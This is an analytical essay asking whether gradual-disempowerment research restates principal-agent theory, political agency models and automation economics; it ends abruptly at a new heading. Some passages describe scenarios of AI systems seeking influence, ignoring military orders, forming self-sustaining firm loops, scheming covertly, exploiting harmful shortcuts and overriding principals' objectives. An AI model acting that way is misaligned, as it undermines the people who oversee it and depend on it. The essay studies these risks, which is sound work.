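# Does Research on Structural AI Risk Merely Repackage Economics and Political Science?

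## The gradual disempowerment argument and the charge against it

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could permanently lose influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) gradually replaces them in social institutions. This could happen without machines rebelling or any company or government planning it. Firms adopt AI because it costs less than staff, governments adopt it because their rivals do, and after enough of these individually sensible choices, people can no longer control the economy or the state.

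*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the claim its name and its fullest statement. A version appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A reader trained in economics or political science may find much of it familiar. Economists have long studied what happens to wages when machines do the work, and political scientists have long studied rulers who live on oil revenue and so can ignore their subjects. This overlap raises the suspicion that AI researchers have repackaged what scholars in other disciplines already knew. Whether the suspicion is fair depends on what the argument claims and what would count as repackaging.

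### Structural risk

The argument describes one of several concerns that researchers call structural risks. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea when analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The railways may have helped to bring on the war and widen it, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

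The two writers then ask how AI changes the incentives people act under, and how existing incentives shape the AI that people build. Their example of the second is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Other engineers in their position would have felt the same pressure.

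The term caught on quickly. By July 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* listed structural risks beside safety failures and misuse. But its boundaries have stayed loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is "structural". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats structural risk as a category, which it defines as harms from the interaction of many agents where no single agent is at fault. It mostly sets the category aside, on the grounds that it is very large and each risk in it often needs its own remedy. A usable definition that fits most of these writers is that structural AI risk is harm that arises from how AI changes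 incentives and institutions, and needs neither a malicious user nor a malfunctioning system.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe openly borrowed the concept of "structure" from social science. They also asked social scientists and historians to join the work, since many of them spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody wanted. They complained that these scholars, with the partial exception of economists, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

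The argument moved in a few more steps from structure in general to humanity as a whole losing control. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sketched one such scenario in 2019. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) then sorted society-wide harms from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. Its first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which no one in particular is mainly responsible. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

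Critch and Russell's fictional example, the production web, goes further. Software that assists managers comes to do the managers' jobs, and companies that insist on keeping people fall behind companies that don't. Automated firms in materials, utilities, freight and manufacturing find it quicker to trade with one another, and eventually form a loop that needs no input from anyone outside it. For much of the story, life gets better in almost every country because goods get cheaper. But once the loop closes, the firms have no commercial reason to look after people, and by the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on those firms for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Critch and Russell cite oil and tobacco companies' interference with their regulators to make it plausible that an industry could slip out of its makers' control. Such interference is standard material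 in political economy, so the story already drew on some older theory before anyone raised the question of repackaging.

### The six claims

In AI research, "alignment" means agreement between what a system pursues and what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Their case rests on six claims, paraphrased below.

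1. Large societal systems, such as economies and states, currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to work at all.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
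4. Some systems already reward results that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do and so widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so that misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest.
6. If several systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. Such a loss, if permanent, would be an existential catastrophe.

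The argument depends mostly on claim 2. *Explicit alignment* is deliberate steering, while *implicit alignment* is the need for human labour and cooperation. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

The paper's illustration for the economy is coffee. People want coffee and can pay for it, so it is profitable to grow, ship and brew it, and the economy ends up serving a human want without any central order to do so. Go one step further back and the implicit kind of alignment comes into view. Most coffee drinkers pay out of wages. They have wages because firms need their work, and a firm that needs people's work also needs those people to be alive, trained and willing to turn up. Now suppose AI does the work. People like coffee as much as before, but the wages have gone, and a person with nothing to spend gives no grower a reason to plant. The land and electricity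 can go to whatever the remaining buyers want, and many of the remaining buyers could be automated firms. (Dividends or state benefits could replace the wages, of course. In that case a great deal hangs on whether the state goes on protecting property and paying the benefits.)

States are the second system. Citizens control them explicitly by voting. They also control them implicitly, because governments tax people who work and recruit their soldiers, police and clerks from the population, so a government that loses the cooperation of enough people can't do much. The third system is culture. People control it explicitly by choosing what to read and believe, and implicitly by carrying it, since a set of beliefs that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, otherwise a critic of the paper, praises the point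 that culture has so far evolved within limits that keep people economically productive, and that AI would remove those limits by making human labour obsolete.

The argument also has to explain why explicit control, such as voting, would weaken. Pensioners can vote whether or not the state needs their labour. The reply has to be that votes count only because officials carry out the result, and that officials do so partly out of respect for the law and partly because it is hard to govern against a population that does the work. If that is right, explicit control depends partly on implicit control and weakens when implicit control is lost. How much it weakens is an empirical question, and older theories of the state are very useful for answering it.

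Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment and apply them to each of the three systems. Under *relative disempowerment*, people lose their share of influence while staying well off. A family might drink better coffee than ever but have no influence over the direction of the economy. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people lose the means to meet basic needs, for example because other buyers outbid them for land and energy. This distinction often matters in arguments about the paper. Showing that automation will make people rich answers at most the fear of absolute disempowerment, since rich people may still lose influence. People could also lose their share of income without starving, so Claim 6 needs a further step from relative to absolute disempowerment.

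Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, draws finer distinctions, though he is writing about AI systems that actively seize power. He defines domination as subjection to illegitimate power, incapacitation as loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, and disenfranchisement as humanity's loss of influence, as a species, over how civilisation develops. Absolute disempowerment looks like incapacitation, and relative disempowerment, taken far enough, looks like disenfranchisement. The gradual disempowerment argument does not depend on domination, because it does not require a ruler.

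By Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, humanity as a species has not lost its influence while even one human dictator decides where society goes. Davidson disagrees with the paper on this point, because he expects the economic dynamics to concentrate power among some humans rather than take it from all of them. The difference matters a lot for the charge of repackaging, since the concentration of power among a few people is a core subject of economics and political science, and the loss of power by all humans is much less so.

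### The charge

A critic who wants to make the charge stick should go through the claims one at a time and name an owner for each.

Public choice and principal-agent theory both start from claim 1, that institutions serve people only under the right conditions. Public choice is the study of politics that treats voters, officials and lobbies as self-interested actors. Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics about getting someone to act on your behalf when you cannot fully observe or control what they do. Claim 2, that rulers listen because they need something from the ruled, is the idea behind the fiscal contract, in which rulers concede representation in exchange for taxes they cannot easily take by force. Bellicist theory adds the need for an army, arguing that preparing for war built modern states and made rulers bargain with those who paid and fought.

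Economists and political scientists have both studied what happens when the need goes away (claim 3). Work on automation explains how machines can push down the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, and work on the rentier state describes governments that live on outside income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. For organisations that chase rewards at the public's expense (claim 4), the critic can cite public choice theory on lobbies, principal-agent theory on unfaithful agents, or the Frankfurt School on the "culture industry", its name for mass entertainment produced like any other commodity. The idea that money buys political power, which then makes more money (claim 5), is common in political economy. The argument's ending (claim 6) recalls Marx, who described capital as a process with a logic of its own that even the capitalists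 have to obey.

The critic concludes that the 2025 paper repeats older arguments about oil or machinery with "AI" substituted in, and that it lacks the data and known exceptions that economics and political science have collected.

The charge is serious because it matches each step of the argument to a specific mechanism from an existing theory, rather than pointing to a general resemblance. Its weakness is that it needs seven or eight theories to cover one argument, and an argument can be new as a whole even if other people thought of every part. The theories also don't obviously fit together. Marx and the public-choice economists, for example, disagree about what a state is.

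Published writing tends to make only parts of the charge. The economist Robin Hanson came close to making it in 2019, years before the paper, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to Christiano's scenario. Hanson read the scenario as a story about agents who fail their principals and objected that it does not fit the large economics literature on that subject. He allowed that the relation between humans and AI might be special in some way, but wrote that the burden of argument should lie with those who say the case is radically different.

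Hanson's point is nearly the opposite of the charge of repackaging, though it is easy to confuse with that charge. He claims that economists' models do not predict the catastrophe. If he is right, gradual disempowerment cannot be principal-agent theory restated, because the two contradict each other, and one of them is wrong about AI. For each theory, a critic has to choose between arguing that it already contained the disempowerment argument and arguing that it shows the argument to be false.

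Other writers draw on the older ideas without accusing anyone of repackaging them. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick describes a risk that requires no malign actors and no malfunction, because AI only has to amplify existing trends, above all the concentration of capital. This is nearly the definition of structural AI risk, but Butterick names capitalism as the cause. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, writes about AI, democracy and existential risk in economic terms. He finds the closest precedent in colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies, and his main remedies include competition policy.

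*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and calls rentier states "a similar phenomenon". The reasoning is that states funded by oil have little incentive to look after their people, and states that tax AI capital instead of workers would lose that incentive too. The parallel is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That poorly describes the two Gulf monarchies, whose citizens have little political say but comparatively high incomes. These monarchies are at most a precedent for relative disempowerment.

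AI researchers can easily miss these neighbouring literatures. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, traces the thesis to Christiano, to a 2022 essay by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on how human-like AI reduces workers' bargaining power, and to Critch and Russell. The older literature he adds covers human factors in automation, such as operators losing skills they no longer practise. The list includes no classics on taxation, public choice or capital.

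### What would count as repackaging

"Repackaging" can mean at least four things, and not all of them deserve criticism. The first is restating an old theory, which adds nothing. The second is translating it into another field's vocabulary, as when "implicit alignment" stands in for a ruler's dependence on taxpayers. This doesn't improve the theory, but it may reach people who don't read political science. The third is applying the theory to a case its inventors never considered and drawing new conclusions from the old premises, which is a large part of ordinary scientific work. The fourth is extending the theory, by dropping an assumption or adding a mechanism, because it cannot handle the new case as it stands.

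Oil states show the difference between the last two. Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from taxing a handful of AI companies. Theorists of the rentier state can treat that money much as they treat oil money, which is application. Now suppose AI also replaces the police and the army. An oil monarch still needs human guards, who can change sides. A theory that relies on this possibility, perhaps implicitly, needs a new part before it can be used on a ruler whose guards are machines.

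Three tests help to sort the cases:

- Does the older theory have the same mechanism, meaning the same causal steps and not only the same ending?
- Does it make the same predictions, including predictions about where the harm will fail to appear and what would prevent it?
- Does it already cover the case in which AI replaces nearly all human work?

If all three answers are yes, the claim is a restatement or a translation, depending only on its wording. If the mechanism is the same but nobody had considered the case, one has to check whether the theory's assumptions still hold there. If they do, the newer author has applied the theory, and if one of them fails, the newer author has to extend it. If the mechanism differs, the claim does not repackage that theory, however similar the two sound. For example, people might lose political influence because the government no longer needs their taxes,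 or because they spend their evenings with machine-made entertainment and stop caring. A reform that fixes one of these problems would not fix the other, even though the result is the same.

The third test is the hardest to apply. Every society studied so far has run on human labour, so no older theory has direct evidence from a society that needs none. An older theory may still apply to such a society if its reasoning holds as the need for human workers falls towards zero.

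People can also abuse the tests by describing an argument too vaguely or too specifically. Almost any argument looks old when summarized as "the weak suffer when the strong stop needing them," and mentioning language models is enough to make it look new. A fair description uses the same level of detail as the older theory's predictions.

In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues present the paper as a generalisation of earlier work on single systems, which in the terms above is a claim to have extended it. Finding claims 2 and 3 in the theory of taxation would therefore weaken that claim only slightly, but the claim would be much weaker if an older author had already joined economy, state and culture into one argument about the end of human labour.

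Failing to cite earlier work is a separate fault from repackaging it. A paper that cites none of its precursors can still contain something new, since people sometimes rediscover part of an old theory on the way to a better one, and a paper that cites them all may add nothing. Missing citations deny earlier authors credit and leave readers unaware of the evidence and failed remedies that the older discipline has recorded, but they don't show whether two mechanisms are the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites older social theory, so a critic who says it was written without knowledge of the relevant literature needs to identify which works were missed and what in the argument they would change.

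## Principal-agent theory

Suppose a business owner hires a manager. The owner wants profit, while the manager also wants an easy job. The owner can read the accounts but can't watch the manager all day. Economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent. The same description seems to fit a person who hands work to an AI system, so principal-agent theory is a natural place to look for an older version of the gradual disempowerment argument.

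### Hidden effort and agency rent

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, considered a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. While he owns everything, a needlessly grand office priced at 1,000 dollars costs him the full amount. Once outsiders hold 40 per cent of the shares, it costs him only 600, so he buys more such comforts. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling counted three costs: what the principal (here, the outside shareholders) spends on watching the agent (the manager), what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and whatever loss remains after that.

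Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, worked out what contract a principal should offer when she sees only the result, which depends on luck as well as the agent's effort. A fixed wage gives the agent no reason to work hard. Tying pay to results gives him one but makes him bear risk he would rather avoid, so the best contract balances incentives against risk. Holmström also showed that any further signal that carries information about the agent's effort can improve the contract.

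In the basic version of this model, the agent earns no more than he could elsewhere, because the principal can cut his pay as far as necessary after a bad result. Under *limited liability*, pay cannot fall below some floor, such as zero. The agent can then earn an *agency rent*, the amount he gets above his next best option because the principal cannot fully observe or control him.

Suppose effort costs the agent 4 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Success is worth 100 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. The agent's next best option is also worth nothing, and his pay can't go below zero. If the principal pays a bonus b for success, the agent expects 0.9b − 4 when he works and 0.5b when he shirks. He works only if 0.4b is at least 4, so the bonus must be at least 10. With a bonus of 10, his expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, which is the agency rent.

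If shirking instead succeeds with probability 0.7, success is weaker evidence of effort, so the bonus has to rise to 4/0.2 = 20 and the rent rises to 14. The table includes a third case.

| Chance of success when shirking | Bonus needed | Agent's rent | Principal's gain with the bonus | Principal's gain with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 81 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 72 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 54 | 80 |

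A principal who could see the effort would pay 4 for it and keep 86. When effort is hidden, she keeps less than that in every row, but she still gains a lot by delegating. In the last row she does better to offer no bonus and accept the shirking. With these numbers the rent never exceeds about 15, because past that point she stops trying to motivate the agent.

The damage in the model is also small by assumption, because the principal can always decline to hire and the worst an agent can do is fail to produce the 100. Much of the argument between economists and AI researchers was about whether those assumptions hold for AI.

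### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents a two-part scenario, with the disclaimer that "None of the concerns in this post are novel".

In the first part of Christiano's scenario, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while goals they can't measure fall behind. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and if it uses trial and error to lower that number, it will find whichever works. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they are having an impact. For a while people get richer, and they notice such gaps and patch the measures, until the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano grants that the early stages look much like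 corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions.

In the second part of Christiano's account, some AI systems come to seek influence. Training cannot easily weed them out, because performing well in training is also a good way to gain influence. They remain useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock sets off a chain of automation failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it. The first part is close to gradual disempowerment, while the second adds AI systems that seek influence, which the 2025 argument does not rely on.

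Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, took Christiano to mean that AI agents would extract so much rent, and people would lose so much through agency failures, that they would end up worse off than before. Hanson thought it more plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so someone who delegates twice as much gets about twice the value and loses about twice as much to agency problems. Economists have found many things that make agency harder, such as hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate with one another, but Hanson wrote that the agent's intelligence is not among them. Models of agency usually assume perfectly rational agents already, and the rents in these models are typically modest.

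Hanson's illustration is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better by choosing abler ministers. Edward V is a possible counterexample. He came to the English throne at twelve in 1483, and his uncle and protector, Richard, took it from him within three months. But adult kings have also lost their thrones to trusted servants, so the case is weak evidence that clever agents are especially dangerous to weak principals. It is better evidence that an agent may stop acting as an agent at all when nobody can punish him.

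Christiano answered that he did not expect unusually high rents. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) quotes his explanation. AI systems would become collectively rich through agency rents, and people, until then the only superpower, would have a competitor. Unless there was conflict, people would still be better off in absolute terms, much as a rising China makes Americans better off. The problem, he wrote, is that "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". Kulveit and colleagues named this relative disempowerment about five years later.

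Hanson found the answer baffling. In September 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*) that he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the scenario, but Christiano now seemed to be worried about the redistribution of wealth. Hanson said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI should do so more, or more suddenly, than other changes. His own reply to Christiano had described AIs that earn income, save it and eventually control most capital, but he had set this aside as a well-known concern that was different from Christiano's.

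The two men were closer on the mechanism than their exchange suggests. Their difference still matters for the charge of repackaging, because Christiano had moved the main harm outside the agency model. An agent who earns a rent of 5 on every job may grow rich over many jobs, but the model doesn't cover what he does with the money. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with her pay and later shoots the principal, which is a serious harm but not part of agency rent.

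Carlier and Davidson (Davidson later criticised the 2025 paper) concluded that the agency literature doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario, but that we can't learn much about the scenario from it either. They thought agency models could still help estimate how rich AI systems might become. Complex tasks are hard to monitor, which raises the rents agents can earn. But AIs are easy to copy, so principals might be able to make many near-identical agents compete, which would lower those rents.

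They also explained why existing results don't transfer easily. After a long search and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists have mostly studied the reverse, such as a sophisticated firm that exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with. The models are also brittle, because small changes in their assumptions can completely change the best contract. According to a standard textbook they quote, the field has very few general results.

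Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom they consulted, said that a model without this assumption is easy to write. A principal might reward an agent for cutting carbon dioxide without realising that one way of doing so would kill everyone. The same problem arises in the earlier example if the agent also has a shortcut that takes no effort, always succeeds, and does 500 worth of damage that the principal never thought of. With a bonus of 10, the agent earns 10 from the shortcut and expects only 5 from honest effort, so he takes the shortcut and leaves the principal 410 worse off than if she had never hired him.

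The agent's rent in this case is still only 10, so losses can be large even when rents are small. But the disaster follows immediately from assuming that a harmful shortcut exists and that the principal is unaware of it. Garrett suggested that this may be why economists have given such models little attention. The hard question is whether real AI systems will have such shortcuts, and we can't answer it by building a model that assumes one.

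Carlier and Davidson's treatment of enforcement is less convincing. Most agency models assume that a court will enforce the contract, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might not be able to do this against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that if people could not enforce contracts with AIs, they would promptly notice and stop using them. But according to the gradual disempowerment argument, competition would keep them from stopping, and a model with one principal who is free not to hire leaves out that pressure.

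Hanson was unimpressed by the list of limitations. In forum comments collected on LessWrong under *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, he called "brittle" and "limited" generic complaints that could be made about theory in any field. He added that real agency relations contain plenty of unawareness, so if models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to add it. A comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* is blunter, calling such replies "generic excuses" and an obvious attempt to ignore a literature. Davidson conceded part of this. He agreed that a scenario in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than anyone implies unawareness on a scale unlike ordinary human cases, and that this counts against the scenario. But he thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally if a massive intelligence gap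 did open suddenly.

The rejoinder works well against the complaint about brittleness, which would otherwise excuse people from reading any economics at all, but less well against the complaint that the relevant models are missing. Hanson had claimed that economists do have models of limited principals with perfectly rational agents, and that these models don't show huge added rents. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, searched the five reviews cited in Hanson's original post, found no such models, and asked him which ones he meant. A commenter then checked three papers linked in response and found that they covered limited agents with rational principals, or equal limits on both sides. Hardly anyone seems to have modelled this case, so it is only weak reassurance that economists had not found smarter agents to be more dangerous.

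### From thought experiment to AI agents

In 2019 AI agents were mostly hypothetical. Since then researchers have been able to observe language models that carry out tasks for people, and some describe the results in the terms of agency theory. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin-Men*, gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. They argue that AI safety involves many designers, users and agents with different values, which makes it partly an economic problem. (The agent in such a problem need not be the AI system. A user could treat the developer as the agent, since the developer chooses how much effort to put into making the system behave.)

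*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and charges that research on AI "scheming" repackages economics. An AI agent schemes when it secretly pursues goals that its principal does not share, and AI researchers have coined terms such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" for varieties of this behaviour. According to the paper, economists had already defined these ideas in mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested people with private information produce a good result. The paper applies the same analysis whether the principal delegating to a language model is a person or another language model, and it calls the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does "agency loss".

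This charge has considerable merit. Scheming combines hidden information with misaligned goals, the two ingredients of an agency problem, and the mathematics is much the same whether the schemer is a manager or a machine. At least some AI safety vocabulary may therefore restate existing concepts in new terms. But even if the paper is right about scheming, that doesn't show it is right about gradual disempowerment, because the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI to scheme.

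### When every AI obeys

Kulveit and colleagues write that societal systems can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows the local goals it was given. They also list obedience among the reasons governments would want AI. Officials can build their own power bases, take bribes, or challenge their superiors out of conviction, while AI systems do none of this if someone controls them successfully.

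Suppose the principal in the first row of the table can replace her human agent with a machine. The machine costs 4 to run, the same as the human's cost of effort, and it also succeeds nine times in ten. The only difference is that it always does as it is told. She switches because the machine leaves her with 86 and the human leaves her with 81. Her entire gain of 5 is the rent the human earned by being hard to monitor. In the second row, where effort is harder to infer, she would gain 14.

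Agency theory explains one of the motives for replacing people in gradual disempowerment. Workers earn part of their pay, and officials perhaps have part of their influence, because nobody can fully control them. Replacing them with obedient machines removes that pay and influence. The motive is strongest when the machines are reliable, so progress in making AI do what its operator wants could speed up the replacement.

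By the usual standard of agency theory, nothing has gone wrong here, because the principal gets what she asked for and no agent is cheating her. The worker has lost an income, but in the model this counts only as a saving for the principal. Economists could treat the wider effects as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, but that is a different theory with different remedies. Better monitoring reduces agency problems, whereas in this example better monitoring of the machine makes the worker dispensable.

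Agency failures could still make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour that is too fast, large and complex to follow, and without close supervision, ordinary misbehaviour would add to the loss of influence. But the argument is meant to hold even without such misbehaviour, so the mechanism fails the first test of repackaging, at least as long as the principal is the person who operates the AI.

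### Citizens as the principal

A defender of principal-agent theory can choose a different principal. In political agency models, the citizens are the principal and the government is their agent. If citizens lose control of their government, that looks like an agency failure even when every machine obeys the officials who run it.

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, modelled officeholders whose interests differ from those of the people they represent. Voters can't offer politicians a bonus contract, but they can refuse to re-elect them. This restrains politicians who want to stay in office, but not in their last term. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, added hidden action. Voters see how well off they are but not how hard the incumbent worked, so they set a standard and re-elect anyone who meets it. If the standard is too high, the incumbent gives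 up on re-election and serves himself. If each voter judges him only by what he did for that voter, he can play them off against one another and escape control, so voters do better to judge him by how the country as a whole has done.

In a textbook simplification, an official can take 100 in one term, but voters re-elect him only if he takes no more than r. He values each future term at 80 per cent of the one before it. If he takes 100, he loses office. If he takes r in every term for ever, the total is worth r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. He stays within the limit only if 5r is at least 100, so voters must let him take 20 a term, which is his agency rent.

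AI can enter this model in several ways. If automated administration lets the official grab 200, the rent doubles to 40. If AI helps voters see what officials are doing, the voters may be able to hold them to a tougher standard. Whether the voters have jobs does not matter in either case. Taken literally, the model implies that replacing all human labour would leave elections about as effective as before, which contradicts claim 3 of the gradual disempowerment argument.

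The contradiction depends on both models' assumption that an official who loses an election leaves office. Suppose instead that he stays on after losing with probability s. Grabbing 100 every term until he is removed is then worth 100/(1 − 0.8s), and the least that voters must let him take per term rises to 20/(1 − 0.8s). This is about 33 when s is 0.5, about 71 when s is 0.9, and the full 100 when s is 1. In that last case, officials still hold elections and count the votes correctly, but the results no longer limit what he takes.

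This gives a fairly precise version of the dispute about explicit and implicit alignment. Barro and Ferejohn analysed explicit control more carefully than *Gradual Disempowerment* does. Both in effect set s to zero, which is reasonable in a stable democracy, where soldiers and civil servants would refuse to serve a leader who lost an election but stayed on. Kulveit and colleagues in effect claim that AI would raise s by making such people unnecessary. If they are right, political agency theory does not yet cover this case, and the 2025 argument extends the theory rather than restating it.

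Even the extended model would cover only the state. Citizens arguably hire a government, and economists have used similar reasoning for lobbying and bureaucracy. But nobody hires an economy or a culture, so the theory has no obvious principal for the other two systems in the argument. The theory also doesn't explain why s is low in some countries and high in others, which depends on what rulers need from the people they rule.

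## The economics of automation

Economists who study automation break production into pieces of work, called *tasks*, and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. In their models, which have no principal, the answers determine what workers earn. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this research for much of what they say about the economy, so it is a likely place to find their argument already made.

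### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Joseph Zeira gave an early version of the task model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998). A firm in his model can buy a machine that saves labour, but the machine is expensive, so the firm buys it only where wages are high enough. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built on this in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They separate three effects:

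- **Displacement.** When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it have to look for other work, which pushes wages down.
- **Productivity.** The task gets cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do.
- **New tasks.** Technology creates work that did not exist before, some of which people do better than machines.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40. Output is an equally weighted Cobb-Douglas function of these tasks. Under this standard formula, buyers spend the same amount on every task, even if one becomes much cheaper. People then receive 60 per cent of all spending, so the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker.

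If machines take ten more of the 100 tasks, the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent. If output rises by only 5 per cent, average pay falls by an eighth, because 0.5 × 1.05 is 0.525, down from 0.6. Average pay stays the same only if output rises by 20 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" if they are good enough to replace workers but not to raise output much. New tasks can restore the labour share. If inventors come up with 25 new tasks and people do all of them, people do 75 tasks out of 125, which is 60 per cent again.

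Now suppose machines take over all but ten of the original 100 tasks, and output grows tenfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 10% |
| Output per worker | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pay per worker | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital, per worker | 40 | 900 |

If the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent while output grows tenfold, pay rises by two thirds and income from capital rises more than twentyfold. Workers who own no capital are better off but have a much smaller part of the economy's spending power, which is relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. Their gain depends on the growth, because output has to grow sixfold just to keep pay level at a 10 per cent labour share, and sixtyfold at 1 per cent.

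So far nothing this dramatic has happened. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the US labour share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found signs of displacement in US payroll records. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held up. Such data can't show whether new tasks will eventually make up for the lost ones.

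### Running out of tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens near the end of this process. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task a person can. They divide jobs into small pieces, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank the pieces by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines take over harder pieces. If the human brain has finite capacity, there is a hardest piece, and machines eventually reach it.

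At this level of detail, the new-task effect looks much weaker. Prompt engineering is a new job, but Korinek and Suh point out that it consists of old activities: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that can do all of these can already do the new job. Earlier automation left people with abilities that machines lacked, and new jobs drew on those abilities. If no such abilities remain, history is a poor guide to whether new jobs will keep wages from falling.

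Their model also explains why wages might rise for a long time and then fall quickly. Its tasks are complements, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. When machines can do half the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of machinery and each remaining task gets 2 units of labour. Labour is scarce, so it earns a high wage. When machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks, every task gets 11 units of machinery or labour, and an extra unit of labour is worth no more than an extra unit of machinery. In the simulation with these quantities, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent, so a worker who judged automation by her pay would approve of it until most of it had happened.

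Investment can delay the drop in wages, because more machinery makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
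| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

Wages may not rise even if people never run out of tasks. With the parameters used in these simulations, wages stagnate at the level of the return on machinery if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, because investment can't keep up.

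The model has one representative household, which owns all the machinery as well as all the labour. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because its income from the machinery rises by more than its wages fall. The simulations show what happens to pay, but they cannot show who ends up poor, because that depends on who owns the machines.

### Land, energy and machines that buy things

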